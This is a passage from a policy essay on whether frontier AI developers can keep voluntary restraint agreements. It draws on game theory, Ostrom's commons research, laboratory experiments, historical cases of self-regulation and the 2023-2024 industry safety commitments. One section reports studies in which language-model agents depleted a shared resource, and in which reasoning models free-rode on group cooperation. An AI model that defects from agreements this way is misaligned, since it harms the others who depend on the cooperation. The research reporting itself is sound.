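Low exposure makes no difference here because a developer that expects the other to keep its word doesn't consider what it would lose if cheated. Both low exposure and the fifth factor, high trust, matter in the stag hunt. If holding back alone yields 0.5 instead of 0, a developer needs at least a one-third chance that its rival will hold back, rather than one-half, to do the same. Under Getting-Even, low exposure hurts because the cheat makes amends by holding back alone, and the less it loses by doing so, the weaker the punishment.

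Shared upside makes members more likely to keep a promise, but in Barrett's model fewer parties join when the benefit from restraint is larger. The five factors are therefore a better guide to whether an agreement will last than to whether everyone will join.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real cases instead of modeling payoffs. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that local users had long managed, and drew eight design principles from the successful ones. The right-hand column applies them to frontier developers.

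| Ostrom's principle | For frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A definition of which companies and models the agreement covers |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with fair shares of costs and benefits | Limits that don't fall mainly on developers that are behind |
| Users help to change the rules | Members revise the limits as methods change |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Auditors with access to computing records |
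| Penalties that start small and grow | Extra inspections first, large fines later |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | A panel that can rule within weeks |
| Government respects users' right to organise | Competition authorities allow the agreement |
| Several layers of organisation for large systems | Company rules within national and international ones |

The models support much of this list. Monitoring shortens the time in which a developer can race unseen, and a quick panel makes bargaining easier. Penalties that start small let a member return after a mistake, as Getting-Even does. They suit a fishery because one night's illegal catch won't wipe out the fish, but they are riskier for AI if the first offence could be decisive. Boundaries also work better for a fishery, where the users can keep outsiders from fishing. AI developers can decide who belongs to their agreement, but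 they can't stop an outsider from building AI.

Ostrom's cases are also weaker evidence than they may seem that agreements can work without any authority. Barrett points out that a central government could potentially have stepped in in these cases. At the Alanya fishery in Turkey, national legislation had already given the local cooperative jurisdiction over such matters.

### Could a pledge cover direction?

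An agreement to favour AI that assists people would have trouble meeting most of these conditions, starting with monitoring. AMIE, the medical chat system, can brief a doctor or take the doctor's place without any change to the model, so an inspector who examined only the technology couldn't tell whether a hospital was keeping its promise. A rule that a person must approve each decision would be easier to check, but a company could satisfy it by having one employee approve thousands of decisions a day. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that even technical experts may find the social impact of AI systems extremely hard to measure.

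Staff numbers are easier to audit, but they change slowly. If replacement of staff takes four rounds to show up in the figures, members must value the next round at least 0.84 times as much as the current one, compared with 0.5 if they could see replacement immediately. Staff numbers also depend on sales, so if members punish every cut, they will punish honest members whose sales have fallen, and if they allow for bad years, cheats will claim to have had one.

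The incentives are also worse, because most of the harm falls on workers. Firms would share some of it through the lost sales *The AI Layoff Trap* describes, but in a whole economy each firm's share is tiny. Suppose that keeping a worker costs a firm $10 a day more than using AI, and that her spending brings one cent a day to every firm in the agreement. By Barrett's reasoning, the members gain nothing until 1,001 firms each keep one worker, and then each firm gains one cent a day. Firms would stay away if taking part in the talks cost them more than that, which is the weakness Dixit and Olson identified.

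A narrower pledge has a better chance. Law practices in one city, for example, might each promise to keep a certain number of junior posts if most of the others did the same. If they were in the stag hunt that Banerjee and Wang describe, assurance that the others would keep their promise would matter more than punishment, at least until better AI made automation more tempting.

Employees could also monitor such a pledge better than outside inspectors. They usually know whether a new tool is helping their colleagues or doing their colleagues' work, and they have a strong reason to report the latter. If the firms gave them a formal role and access to hiring figures, the agreement would follow Ostrom's principle that the monitors of a shared resource should be its users or answer to them. It would also include some of the people at risk in the bargaining, as Coase's argument requires, though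 not the graduates whom the firms never hire.

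## Experiments with people and with AI agents

People in laboratory experiments often keep promises that nobody enforces, even in a prisoner's dilemma, where in theory such promises should have little effect. Researchers can also separate the effects of talk, penalties and the form of an agreement by changing one at a time. Most of these experiments concern shared resources or the climate, and the players usually have a few dollars at stake.

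### Talk and penalties

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared talk alone, penalties alone, and the two together. Their game resembles a fishery that several boats can exhaust. In each round, eight players divided their tokens between a safe market, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared market, where the return per token fell as the group invested more. The group earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the shared market, where each returned 14 cents. One more token would then earn its owner about 13 cents but cost the other seven players a total of about 8 cents. If all eight follow only their own interest, they end up investing 64 tokens in total, and each token returns 7 cents.

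The researchers ran one version with 10 tokens per player and another with 25, where a cheat could do more damage. In the 25-token version, full cooperation was worth only 13 cents a round to each player, or at most about $4 over a session.

When players could not talk, groups in the 10-token version got 37% of the possible gain from the shared market. When they could meet face to face before every round, groups got close to 100%, and players broke their agreements only 5% of the time. The table gives the results for the 25-token version, and a zero in it means the group gained nothing from the shared market.

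| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after paying for penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | −3% | |
| Talk before every round | 62% | |
| Punish, but not talk | 39% | No real improvement |
| Talk once, then punish | 85% | 69% |
| Talk, and set their own penalties | 93% | 90% |

Talking worked even though players saw only the group's total investment and couldn't tell who had cheated. They scolded the unknown cheater, who often went back to the agreed amount. Fines worked badly when players couldn't talk, because players paid to fine each other too often and some did it for revenge.

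The experiment in the last row is the closest to a non-coercive agreement with penalties. Six groups of experienced players could vote on whether to have fines and how large to make them. In the four groups that adopted fines, members then defected from the agreement only 4% of the time. In the two that didn't, members defected 42% of the time, and the groups got 56% of the possible gain. The fines may not explain the whole difference, since groups that agree on fines may also be better at agreeing on other things.

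All eight players took part in these discussions, whereas an AI agreement may leave some developers outside. Walker and two other economists later let only six of the eight talk. When the two outsiders could invest whatever they liked, groups got 6% of the possible gain. In two other versions, the outsiders had to invest between 4 and 12 tokens each, and groups got 69% and 80%. Each version had only three to five groups, but the gap is large. The unrestricted outsiders did harm because they could invest heavily and because they gave the insiders somebody to blame for their own cheating. Members of an AI agreement would have the same excuse if they could see that the race was speeding up but not who was responsible.

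### When nobody knows where the danger starts

A shared resource usually declines gradually, but an AI disaster might happen suddenly once capability passes some level. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how such a threshold affects cooperation. When players knew where the threshold was, fear of crossing it made collective action to avoid it "virtually assured". Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference. Uncertainty about the threshold's location turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed.

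An invented example shows why. Ten players will each lose $30 in a disaster unless together they give at least $100. If each gives $10, a player who holds back $1 saves $1 but loses $30, so nobody does it. Now suppose the required total could be anything from $50 to $150, with every amount equally likely. Holding back $1 raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which costs each player 30 cents on average. The player who holds back therefore gains 70 cents. Every player has the same incentive to hold back every dollar, even though the group loses an average of $3 for each $1 saved.

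Each dollar matters more when the range is narrower. In the example, cheating is no longer profitable when the range is less than $30 wide, say from $86 to $114. Barrett and Dannenberg derived a similar dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and tested it in the laboratory. Behaviour changed sharply around the line, as they had predicted.

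AI developers probably know too little about where the danger threshold lies to cooperate easily. No one knows which capability level is dangerous, and estimates differ by far more than a few percent. The players in these experiments knew that a threshold existed, whereas some developers may doubt that there is one. The most optimistic developer matters most, since it sees the least reason to stop. An agreement would be much easier if developers knew the dangerous level, and perhaps unnecessary if any developer that crossed it would be destroyed along with everyone else.

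Better tests of AI models, or a frightening accident, could narrow the range in which the threshold might lie. But *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that a warning offers "no assurance" that a group will avoid the threshold. In one version of that experiment, the warning left a narrow range, and a group that gave at least $132 was certain to be safe. Groups still did not give that much. The paper compares its results with Barrett and Dannenberg's and suggests that uncertainty may have to fall to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value before people cooperate to avoid crossing it.

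Developers could instead set a limit themselves and penalize anyone who crosses it. In the example with the wide range, a fine of more than 70 cents for every missing dollar makes cheating unprofitable, even though nobody knows any more about the danger. The members would have to agree on the limit and be able to tell when somebody had crossed it, but the limit would not have to be exactly right.

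### One common promise or several separate ones

How the parties negotiate such a line also matters. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, had groups of four negotiate over a computer network about how much to invest in a joint project. The 500 participants in Munich earned about €20 each for a 90-minute session. In the main experiments, the four players had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from the project. Any of them could refuse to join the talks. Those who joined had three minutes to negotiate, and each group used one of three methods:

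- Under separate pledges, each player decided only what to promise personally.
- Under a tailored package, the players tried to agree unanimously on an amount for each of them.
- Under a common minimum, each player proposed one figure for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all who had joined.

The table gives averages for all players, including those who stayed out of the talks, as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

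| | Separate pledges | Tailored package | Common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested when promises were binding | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Promised when promises were not binding | 65% | 25% | 78% |
| Invested when promises were not binding | 34% | 34% | 52% |

The common minimum works because it is a simple form of conditional pledge, in which each player's offer depends on the others'. Suppose every euro invested returns 40 cents to each of the four players. A player who raises a separate pledge by a euro gets back 40 cents. But if the player with the lowest proposal raises it by a euro, all four invest a euro more, and that player gets back €1.60. No player has to invest more than they proposed.

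Tailored packages did badly for a different reason. Only 43% of those negotiations ended in agreement, although the packages that passed were ambitious. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four players identical, so that equal shares were the obvious deal, the tailored package did as well as the common minimum. Frontier developers are far from identical, and a long negotiation over what each should give up could fail in the same way.

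Participation was between 82% and 89% under all three methods, higher than Barrett's theory of free-riding would suggest, though the players had little to gain by staying out. Enforcement raised investment most under the common minimum, by 31 percentage points, compared with 11 under separate pledges. Even without enforcement, the common minimum did slightly better than either alternative did with it.

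For AI, a common minimum might be the share of computing power that every developer must spend on safety. One weakness is that the least willing member sets the level for everyone, so Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that on climate it may be better to start with a club of major players than to include every country. But a club leaves some players out, which is a serious problem if one outsider can cause the disaster. The same requirement can also affect developers very differently. A cap on the size of new models would stop the leader at once, while a laggard could keep building larger models for a year before the cap restricted it.

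### Role-playing the AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-play exercise about the AI race. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. The teams choose policies and divide their research effort, and they may keep either choice secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everybody loses.

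*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. At least 39 included people working, or training to work, in AI development or governance, and four were for groups from AI companies.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. After an agreement, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to defect. Defecting was harder when the teams had set up stronger verification. No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Companies tended to emphasise safety to governments while neglecting it in their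 own research.

The best outcomes usually followed early recognition of the danger, years of building trust, and then an international agreement with strong verification. Governments generally brought about cooperation between companies, by nationalising them or forming partnerships with them. Last-minute negotiations usually failed. When one side was about to win, the runner-up sometimes attacked to stop it.

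The game gives little support to purely voluntary restraint, but it is weak evidence. The facilitators, who had designed the game, relied largely on memory and had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They report general patterns and do not count how many agreements held. Secretly asking players whether to defect may give them the idea. Players who know that a game is about to end also have no future cooperation to protect. Real developers would not know when the race was about to end, though some might believe that it was.

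The players' refusal to delay is harder to dismiss, because many of them already cared about AI risk and would have lost nothing outside the game by delaying. They still deployed once they were playing for a team. Staff at real companies might be more cautious because the danger would be real, but they would also have salaries and shares at stake.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, whose payoffs the first section described, is a simpler and more controlled test. Its finding that falling behind leads to unsafe development matches the behaviour of the desperate runners-up in Intelligence Rising and the weak teams in Armstrong's model. An agreement may therefore last longer if it gives members that are behind a reason to stay, such as access to the leader's safety research.

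### Language models as players

Researchers can also run such games with AI agents in place of people, which is cheap and easy to repeat. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, five language-model agents shared a resource such as a lake of fish. Each month they chose how much to catch and then talked, and the remaining fish multiplied. Most models emptied the lake. Even the best model preserved the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The successes depended on communication, and agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Part of the problem was therefore that agents didn't foresee the results of their choices, and later models should be better at this.

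Better reasoning does not guarantee cooperation. In 2025, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a game in which they could choose whether to join a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated much less than some ordinary models. A model that calculates the payoffs carefully may conclude that it would gain more by free-riding.

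These simulations are weak evidence of how company leaders would behave. An agent in a game has no money or reputation to lose, and its behaviour can change with the model or a few words of the prompt. The simulations would be more relevant if developers used AI agents to negotiate or monitor an agreement, because the agents' tendencies would then affect the result.

### From small stakes to large ones

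Experiments outside universities suggest that the results are not limited to students. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), describes a version of the shared-resource game that more than 200 forest users played in rural Colombia, with broadly the same results. In a related experiment, people in five villages could talk to one another, while those in five other villages faced an outside rule with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the rule took more from the forest than those who talked. In Brazil, fishers who contributed more in a laboratory game also cooperated more at work, where their livelihoods were at stake, by using nets with larger holes that let young fish escape.

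The villagers were still much more like the students than like a frontier developer. They made decisions on their own behalf, in front of people they would meet again. A chief executive who keeps a promise may have to defend it to investors, who can appoint someone else. Scolding that shames a person in a small group may have little effect on a company.

The size of the temptation also matters. In the Indiana experiments by Ostrom and her colleagues, when players could talk repeatedly, giving them 25 tokens instead of 10 raised the defection rate from 5% to 13%, although the sums were still tiny. No player could win the whole resource by cheating once. Players also saw the group's total after every round and had many rounds to respond. By contrast, a developer that hides a large training run might gain a permanent lead before anyone notices.

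The percentages therefore shouldn't be taken as forecasts for AI companies. The comparisons between rules are more useful, because the reasons for many of the differences don't depend on the size of the stakes. Whether players invest a few euros or billions, a common minimum makes each offer conditional and a vague danger line leaves room for excuses. The result for talk without penalties is the least likely to carry over, since it depends on players feeling bound by their word even when they would gain by cheating.

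The experiments are also better evidence about pace than about direction. Overfishing in the laboratory hurts the players themselves, but employees would probably have no part in negotiating an agreement about AI that replaces workers. Firms that talked freely and trusted each other might agree to cut staff together. To test an agreement on direction, researchers would need a game in which some players lose their pay when others automate, and would have to compare the results with and without those players in the negotiation.

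## Voluntary restraint in other industries and sciences

Companies, scientists and governments have promised to hold back at the risk of losing profits, discoveries or military strength. Some kept their word for decades and others for months, while some made promises that changed little. None of these cases closely matches AI, but comparing them helps show which conditions matter for whether voluntary restraint works.

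### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the main US trade association for chemical companies created Responsible Care, a code of conduct that all its members had to adopt. US electric utilities had moved faster after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year to police safety at their plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the idea to a panel that President Carter had set up. INPO's leaders told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission that many in the industry had seen the need within two months of the accident.

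In both industries, the public blamed every company for one company's disaster, so each company had a reason to care how the others behaved. But the two programmes were very different.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms, including most of the largest | Every US utility with a nuclear plant |
| What members promised | Over 100 management practices, with each firm setting its own targets | To meet INPO's standards, which go beyond the regulator's |
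| Who checked | Each firm assessed itself once a year | INPO, through site visits and continuous data |
| Cost of failing | Embarrassment in front of other members | Trouble with insurers, or a report to the regulator |

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the Responsible Care programme made its members cleaner. They took the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The firms that joined were already dirtier than their peers. Once the programme started, they improved no faster than before, while the rest of the industry sped up. Members improved more slowly than non-members in one set of estimates, but the gap was not statistically significant in another set that allowed for lasting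 differences between firms.

Over the same years the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half. A member could therefore have wrongly credited Responsible Care for its cleaner plants, and only a comparison with non-members would have revealed the mistake. Similarly, if an AI company signs a safety pledge and then becomes safer, the pledge may not be the cause.

Later estimates suggest that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% but cut its accidents by more than two thirds, probably because an explosion stops production and makes the news, whereas steady emissions do a company little harm. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others once the programme existed, so members got some of the protection they wanted whether or not they polluted less. AI developers might likewise keep promises that prevent embarrassing failures but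 neglect dangers that outsiders can't see.

INPO is far stricter. In Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), the NRC's chair says INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO has no legal authority over utilities (GAO, *Nuclear Regulation*, 1991), but others can act on what it finds. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He adds that US law makes the operators pay for each other's accidents, so one utility's carelessness can cost all of them money as well as damage their reputations.

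Two other advantages would be hard to copy in AI. Regulation limited competition between utilities, so a plant that closed for repairs didn't lose its customers to a rival. Safety also saved utilities money by preventing emergency shutdowns. An INPO executive estimates that recovering from even a very simple one costs about $10 million.

The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since INPO began, but this is weaker evidence of INPO's effect than it seems. Every plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government also tightened its own rules after 1979.

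New companies entering the industry will also soon test INPO in a way it has not been tested before. Of nine start-ups in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. If the threat of regulation helps keep that culture strong, fewer inspections could weaken it.

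### Biologists who stopped early

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. One could have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have put genes from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, into DNA that could multiply in bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They recommended replacing the pause with safety rules graded by risk, while keeping a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

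Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, yet no violation has come to light. Scientists had little to gain from a secret experiment, since their reward came from publishing, and they would have had to explain themselves to the colleagues and public agencies that decided on their grants. The pause was also short, and a meeting was already planned to decide what came next. A frontier developer, by contrast, can make money from a forbidden training run without telling anyone how it built the product.

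Restraint became harder once researchers were competing to produce a valuable drug. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing other groups to clone the gene for insulin and used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. The NIH's rules also did not bind private companies that took no NIH money.

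A more recent case is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, so it could spread through people, animals and crops. In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries warned against creating one without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says the ability to build mirror life is at least a decade away and finds few foreseeable benefits, because chemists could make useful mirror molecules without it.

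So far the restraint seems to be holding. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be working on mirror organisms, and in November *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) still described them as hypothetical. But there is no formal agreement. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a 2025 conference held in Asilomar's honour produced a statement against creating mirror life, and that a UNESCO ethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. It also quotes biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that no moratorium had followed.

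The scientists also gave up very little. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found only two US government grants for building mirror cells, both from 2019 and together worth nearly $4 million. Mirror life is among the easiest cases for voluntary restraint because no product is close to market and no company's value depends on one.

Even so, biologists disagree about where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would be a big step towards a mirror cell. Some researchers want nobody to build one, while others see a useful tool that is still far from being alive. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write a 2025 warning about mirror life, would rather stop well short of the danger, because a limit set just before it leaves no room for a small breach. David Perrin, a biochemist, doubts the danger. He argues that several common antibiotics should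 work on mirror bacteria and that the evidence they would escape the immune system isn't strong.

Oehm thinks the mirror life debate is easier than most because the useful part (mirror molecules) is separate from the dangerous part (mirror bacteria). Frontier AI has no such separation, since a model that is better at designing drugs may also be better at designing weapons, and the same training improves both abilities. Even for mirror life, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States start work now on legislation and treaties, which take a long time to arrange.

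### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, before they had agreed a treaty. The Soviet Union announced in March that it would stop, having just finished a series of tests. The United States and Britain carried on with tests they had already planned. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most explosions. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend US tests for a year from 31 October, the day treaty talks were due to begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then all three countries stopped.

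The moratorium on nuclear testing was not a treaty. Each government had made a separate public promise, which it expected to keep only while the others kept theirs. Each also monitored the others with its own instruments. A large explosion in the atmosphere was impossible to hide, but a small one underground might have passed for an earthquake or gone unnoticed. During the moratorium, US weapons scientists secretly ran experiments that released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive, and did not count them as tests. An AI developer that had promised not to train larger models would be similarly tempted to define training narrowly.

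The promises weakened before anyone broke them. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had never joined, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and did so the next day. It set off dozens of bombs in about two months, including the most powerful ever exploded.

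The Soviet Union drew international condemnation for breaking the moratorium, and the United States resumed testing. It tested underground within about two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviet Union had gained several months by preparing while it still appeared to comply. Developers could do the same during a pause in training by buying chips, collecting data and planning the next model, so an agreement that covered only training would not protect its members from a rival that prepared during the pause and then broke it.

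The moratorium lasted just under three years, even though the parties were very hostile to each other and had no authority above them. That is more cooperation than the prisoner's dilemma would predict for a single round, but it is a poor result for anyone who needs a lasting limit.

### How long cartels last

Companies in a cartel secretly agree to raise prices or divide up a market. Each member holds back from competing in return for the others doing the same, and no court will enforce the deal because it is illegal. Cartels therefore provide the largest body of evidence on whether rival firms can keep promises to each other without help from the state. Whether competition law would allow AI developers to agree on restraint for safety is a separate question.

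Many cartels last for years. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half survived for at least seven. Almost 80% ended when competition authorities stepped in, sometimes because a member had confessed in return for leniency. About one sixth had already collapsed because members cheated or outside producers grew.

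All these cartels held face-to-face meetings, and 80% exchanged figures on sales, production or prices so members could check on each other. The number of members made no detectable difference to how long a cartel survived, which does not fit the common view that small groups cooperate best. However, most of the cartels were small, with an average of about seven members.

How members responded to broken quotas mattered more. In a third of the cartels, members had agreed in advance how to compensate each other. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm that had sold well over its share by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the firms that had sold less. Cartels with such a scheme were less likely to collapse, while those that punished members were more likely to. The punishment may not have caused the collapses, since Levenstein and Suslow think that cartels that punish often have deeper disagreements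 about prices or shares. Still, many cartels tolerated a little cheating and survived, whereas an agreement could not survive any cheating if its members followed the strategy of racing forever after one breach.

An AI agreement could borrow the idea by requiring a developer that exceeded its limit on computing power to give the other members an amount of computing time equal to the excess, for safety research. This would suit small or accidental breaches, but it would be useless if the extra training had already produced a decisive lead.

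Two of the causes of cartel collapse are relevant to AI. Cartels were more likely to fail when a member couldn't earn enough to pay the interest on its debts, presumably because a firm that may soon go bankrupt cares less about future profits. A developer that needs a better model to raise its next round of funding could also put short-term gains first. New competition ended several cartels too. Chinese producers increased their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel soon gave up. Developers that agreed to slow down could likewise lose their lead to a rival that wasn't at the frontier when they signed.

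Cartel members earn more as soon as prices rise, so they have a more immediate incentive to cooperate than AI developers, who would give up revenue now for a lower risk of disaster later. Cartels also tend to form in slow-moving industries such as chemicals and steel, where an agreement can last seven years without spanning several generations of technology. AI developers would have an advantage over cartels if the law allowed them to act openly and use auditors and contracts.

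The eight-year average is probably too high for cartels in general. Levenstein and Suslow acknowledge that authorities are less likely to notice a cartel that falls apart after a few months. Their survey of earlier research, *What determines cartel success?*, gives an average of about five years but finds that cartels tend to fall into two groups, one that breaks up quickly and another that lasts much longer.

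### Dockworkers and writers

All the agreements described so far limited how much the parties did or how dangerously they did it. The closest parallels to an agreement on the direction of AI are union contracts that restrict the use of machines to replace people.

In October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. They returned to work with a promised pay rise of 62% over six years, on condition that the two sides reached an agreement on automation by mid-January. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), and the employers' group reached a deal a week before the deadline. The deal runs until 30 September 2030, according to the ILA's *International Longshoremen's Association and United States Maritime Alliance Officially Sign Historic Six-Year* (2025).

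Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the dockworkers' contract bars employers from installing equipment that is "devoid of human interaction". Any other new technology needs the union's agreement, and an arbitrator decides if the two sides can't agree. Employers must also add one job for each semi-automated crane, which moves containers part of the way by itself. Dockworkers can easily see whether a crane has an operator and whether the new job exists, so the contract avoids most of the difficulty of deciding what counts as replacing a person.

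The contract slows the replacement of workers and shares the gains, but it doesn't stop the replacement. One operator can watch several semi-automated cranes by video, so even with the added jobs a port needs fewer people. In New Jersey the new workers will maintain the cranes rather than operate them. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already had. The contract also doesn't cover the West Coast, where a different union had accepted fully automated cranes.

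Hollywood writers won limits on AI after a strike of almost five months in 2023. Michigan Public (2023) reported that 99% of those voting approved the contract. Studios can't credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and they must tell writers if any material they give them was generated by AI. Writers may still use AI with the studio's consent. The contract allows AI but protects writers' pay and credit, which makes using AI to assist writers more attractive than using it to replace them.

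The renewal in 2026 was much calmer. Fortune (2026) reported a surprise deal within weeks, and WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) reports that 90% voted in favour. The new contract runs until May 2030 and keeps all the AI protections from 2023. According to a summary by the Writers Guild of America (WGA), it also requires studios to notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but the studio doesn't have to agree to pay. The AI terms also can't create work, and the same summary mentions an industry contraction that has reduced the number of jobs.

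Both contracts are non-coercive in the sense that the employers were free to refuse them. Refusing would have meant a longer strike, but strikers withhold only their own labour, unlike developers that get a chip supplier to cut off a rival. But the contracts are not decentralised, because US law obliges an employer to bargain in good faith with a union that represents its workers, and courts enforce the agreement they reach. Donald Trump, then president-elect, also backed the dockworkers against automation, and the ILA's president gave him "full credit" for the deal. These contracts are evidence that bargaining can influence the direction of technology, but only when the people at risk have legal rights and the power to stop work.

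Labor contracts also address competition between employers. Because one contract covers ports along two coasts, no port there can undercut another by removing its last crane operators. The ports might have achieved the same thing with a promise among themselves, but they would have had no reason to make one.

Few other workers have this much power. Dockworkers can block a large share of US trade, but unions represent only a small minority of private-sector employees, and graduates whom a bank decides not to hire can't strike. Better AI could weaken even the writers, because a strike puts pressure on studios only while they can't produce acceptable scripts without them. The unions may have less bargaining power when both contracts expire in 2030.

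### Conditions for lasting restraint

INPO comes closest to having all the conditions that help: few parties, conduct that others can see, a shared reputation and the backing of a regulator. The other cases suggest that visible conduct and an outside party able to punish a breach matter more than small numbers or a common fear of scandal. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but without inspections or penalties they could protect it by looking responsible. The three governments that paused nuclear testing were few enough to agree quickly, and each could see the others' largest tests, but nobody could penalize the Soviet Union enough to keep it from resuming.

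There are only a few frontier developers, and a disaster at one would probably hurt them all. Their conduct is much harder to see than a nuclear explosion or a crane without an operator, because they make the important decisions inside their own data centres. Judging by these cases, inspection would do more for an AI agreement than another statement of shared principles.

We can't use these cases to estimate the odds that such an agreement would succeed. People remember Asilomar because it worked and the test moratorium because it ended dramatically, but nobody keeps a list of the promises that companies or scientists dropped after a few weeks. Quiet successes are also easy to miss, since an experiment that nobody performs leaves little evidence. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because US law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined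 the programme. They thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries, where the best available account of a voluntary programme may be the one its members wrote.

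## What AI companies promised from 2023 and what they kept

The leading developers have published evidence that they kept most of what they promised the White House in 2023. Those promises covered testing, security and openness, and none required a company to slow down. Some developers later promised to stop if a model became too dangerous, but by mid-2026 four of the largest had weakened or dropped that promise, in some cases because of what their rivals might do.

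### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. These commitments are separate from the White House Accord of September 2026. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that let anyone who steals them run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and to report what their models could and couldn't do. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

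The eighth commitment came closest to addressing the direction of AI development, because it included support for training that helps workers benefit from the technology. But a company could keep that promise without changing its products, by funding courses for the workers they replaced.

The commitments had no penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them. The companies still faced some pressure. The White House said it would "take decisive action" to keep Americans safe, and the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

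The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Their 16 signatories included most of the large US developers as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organisation promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. Each organisation also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

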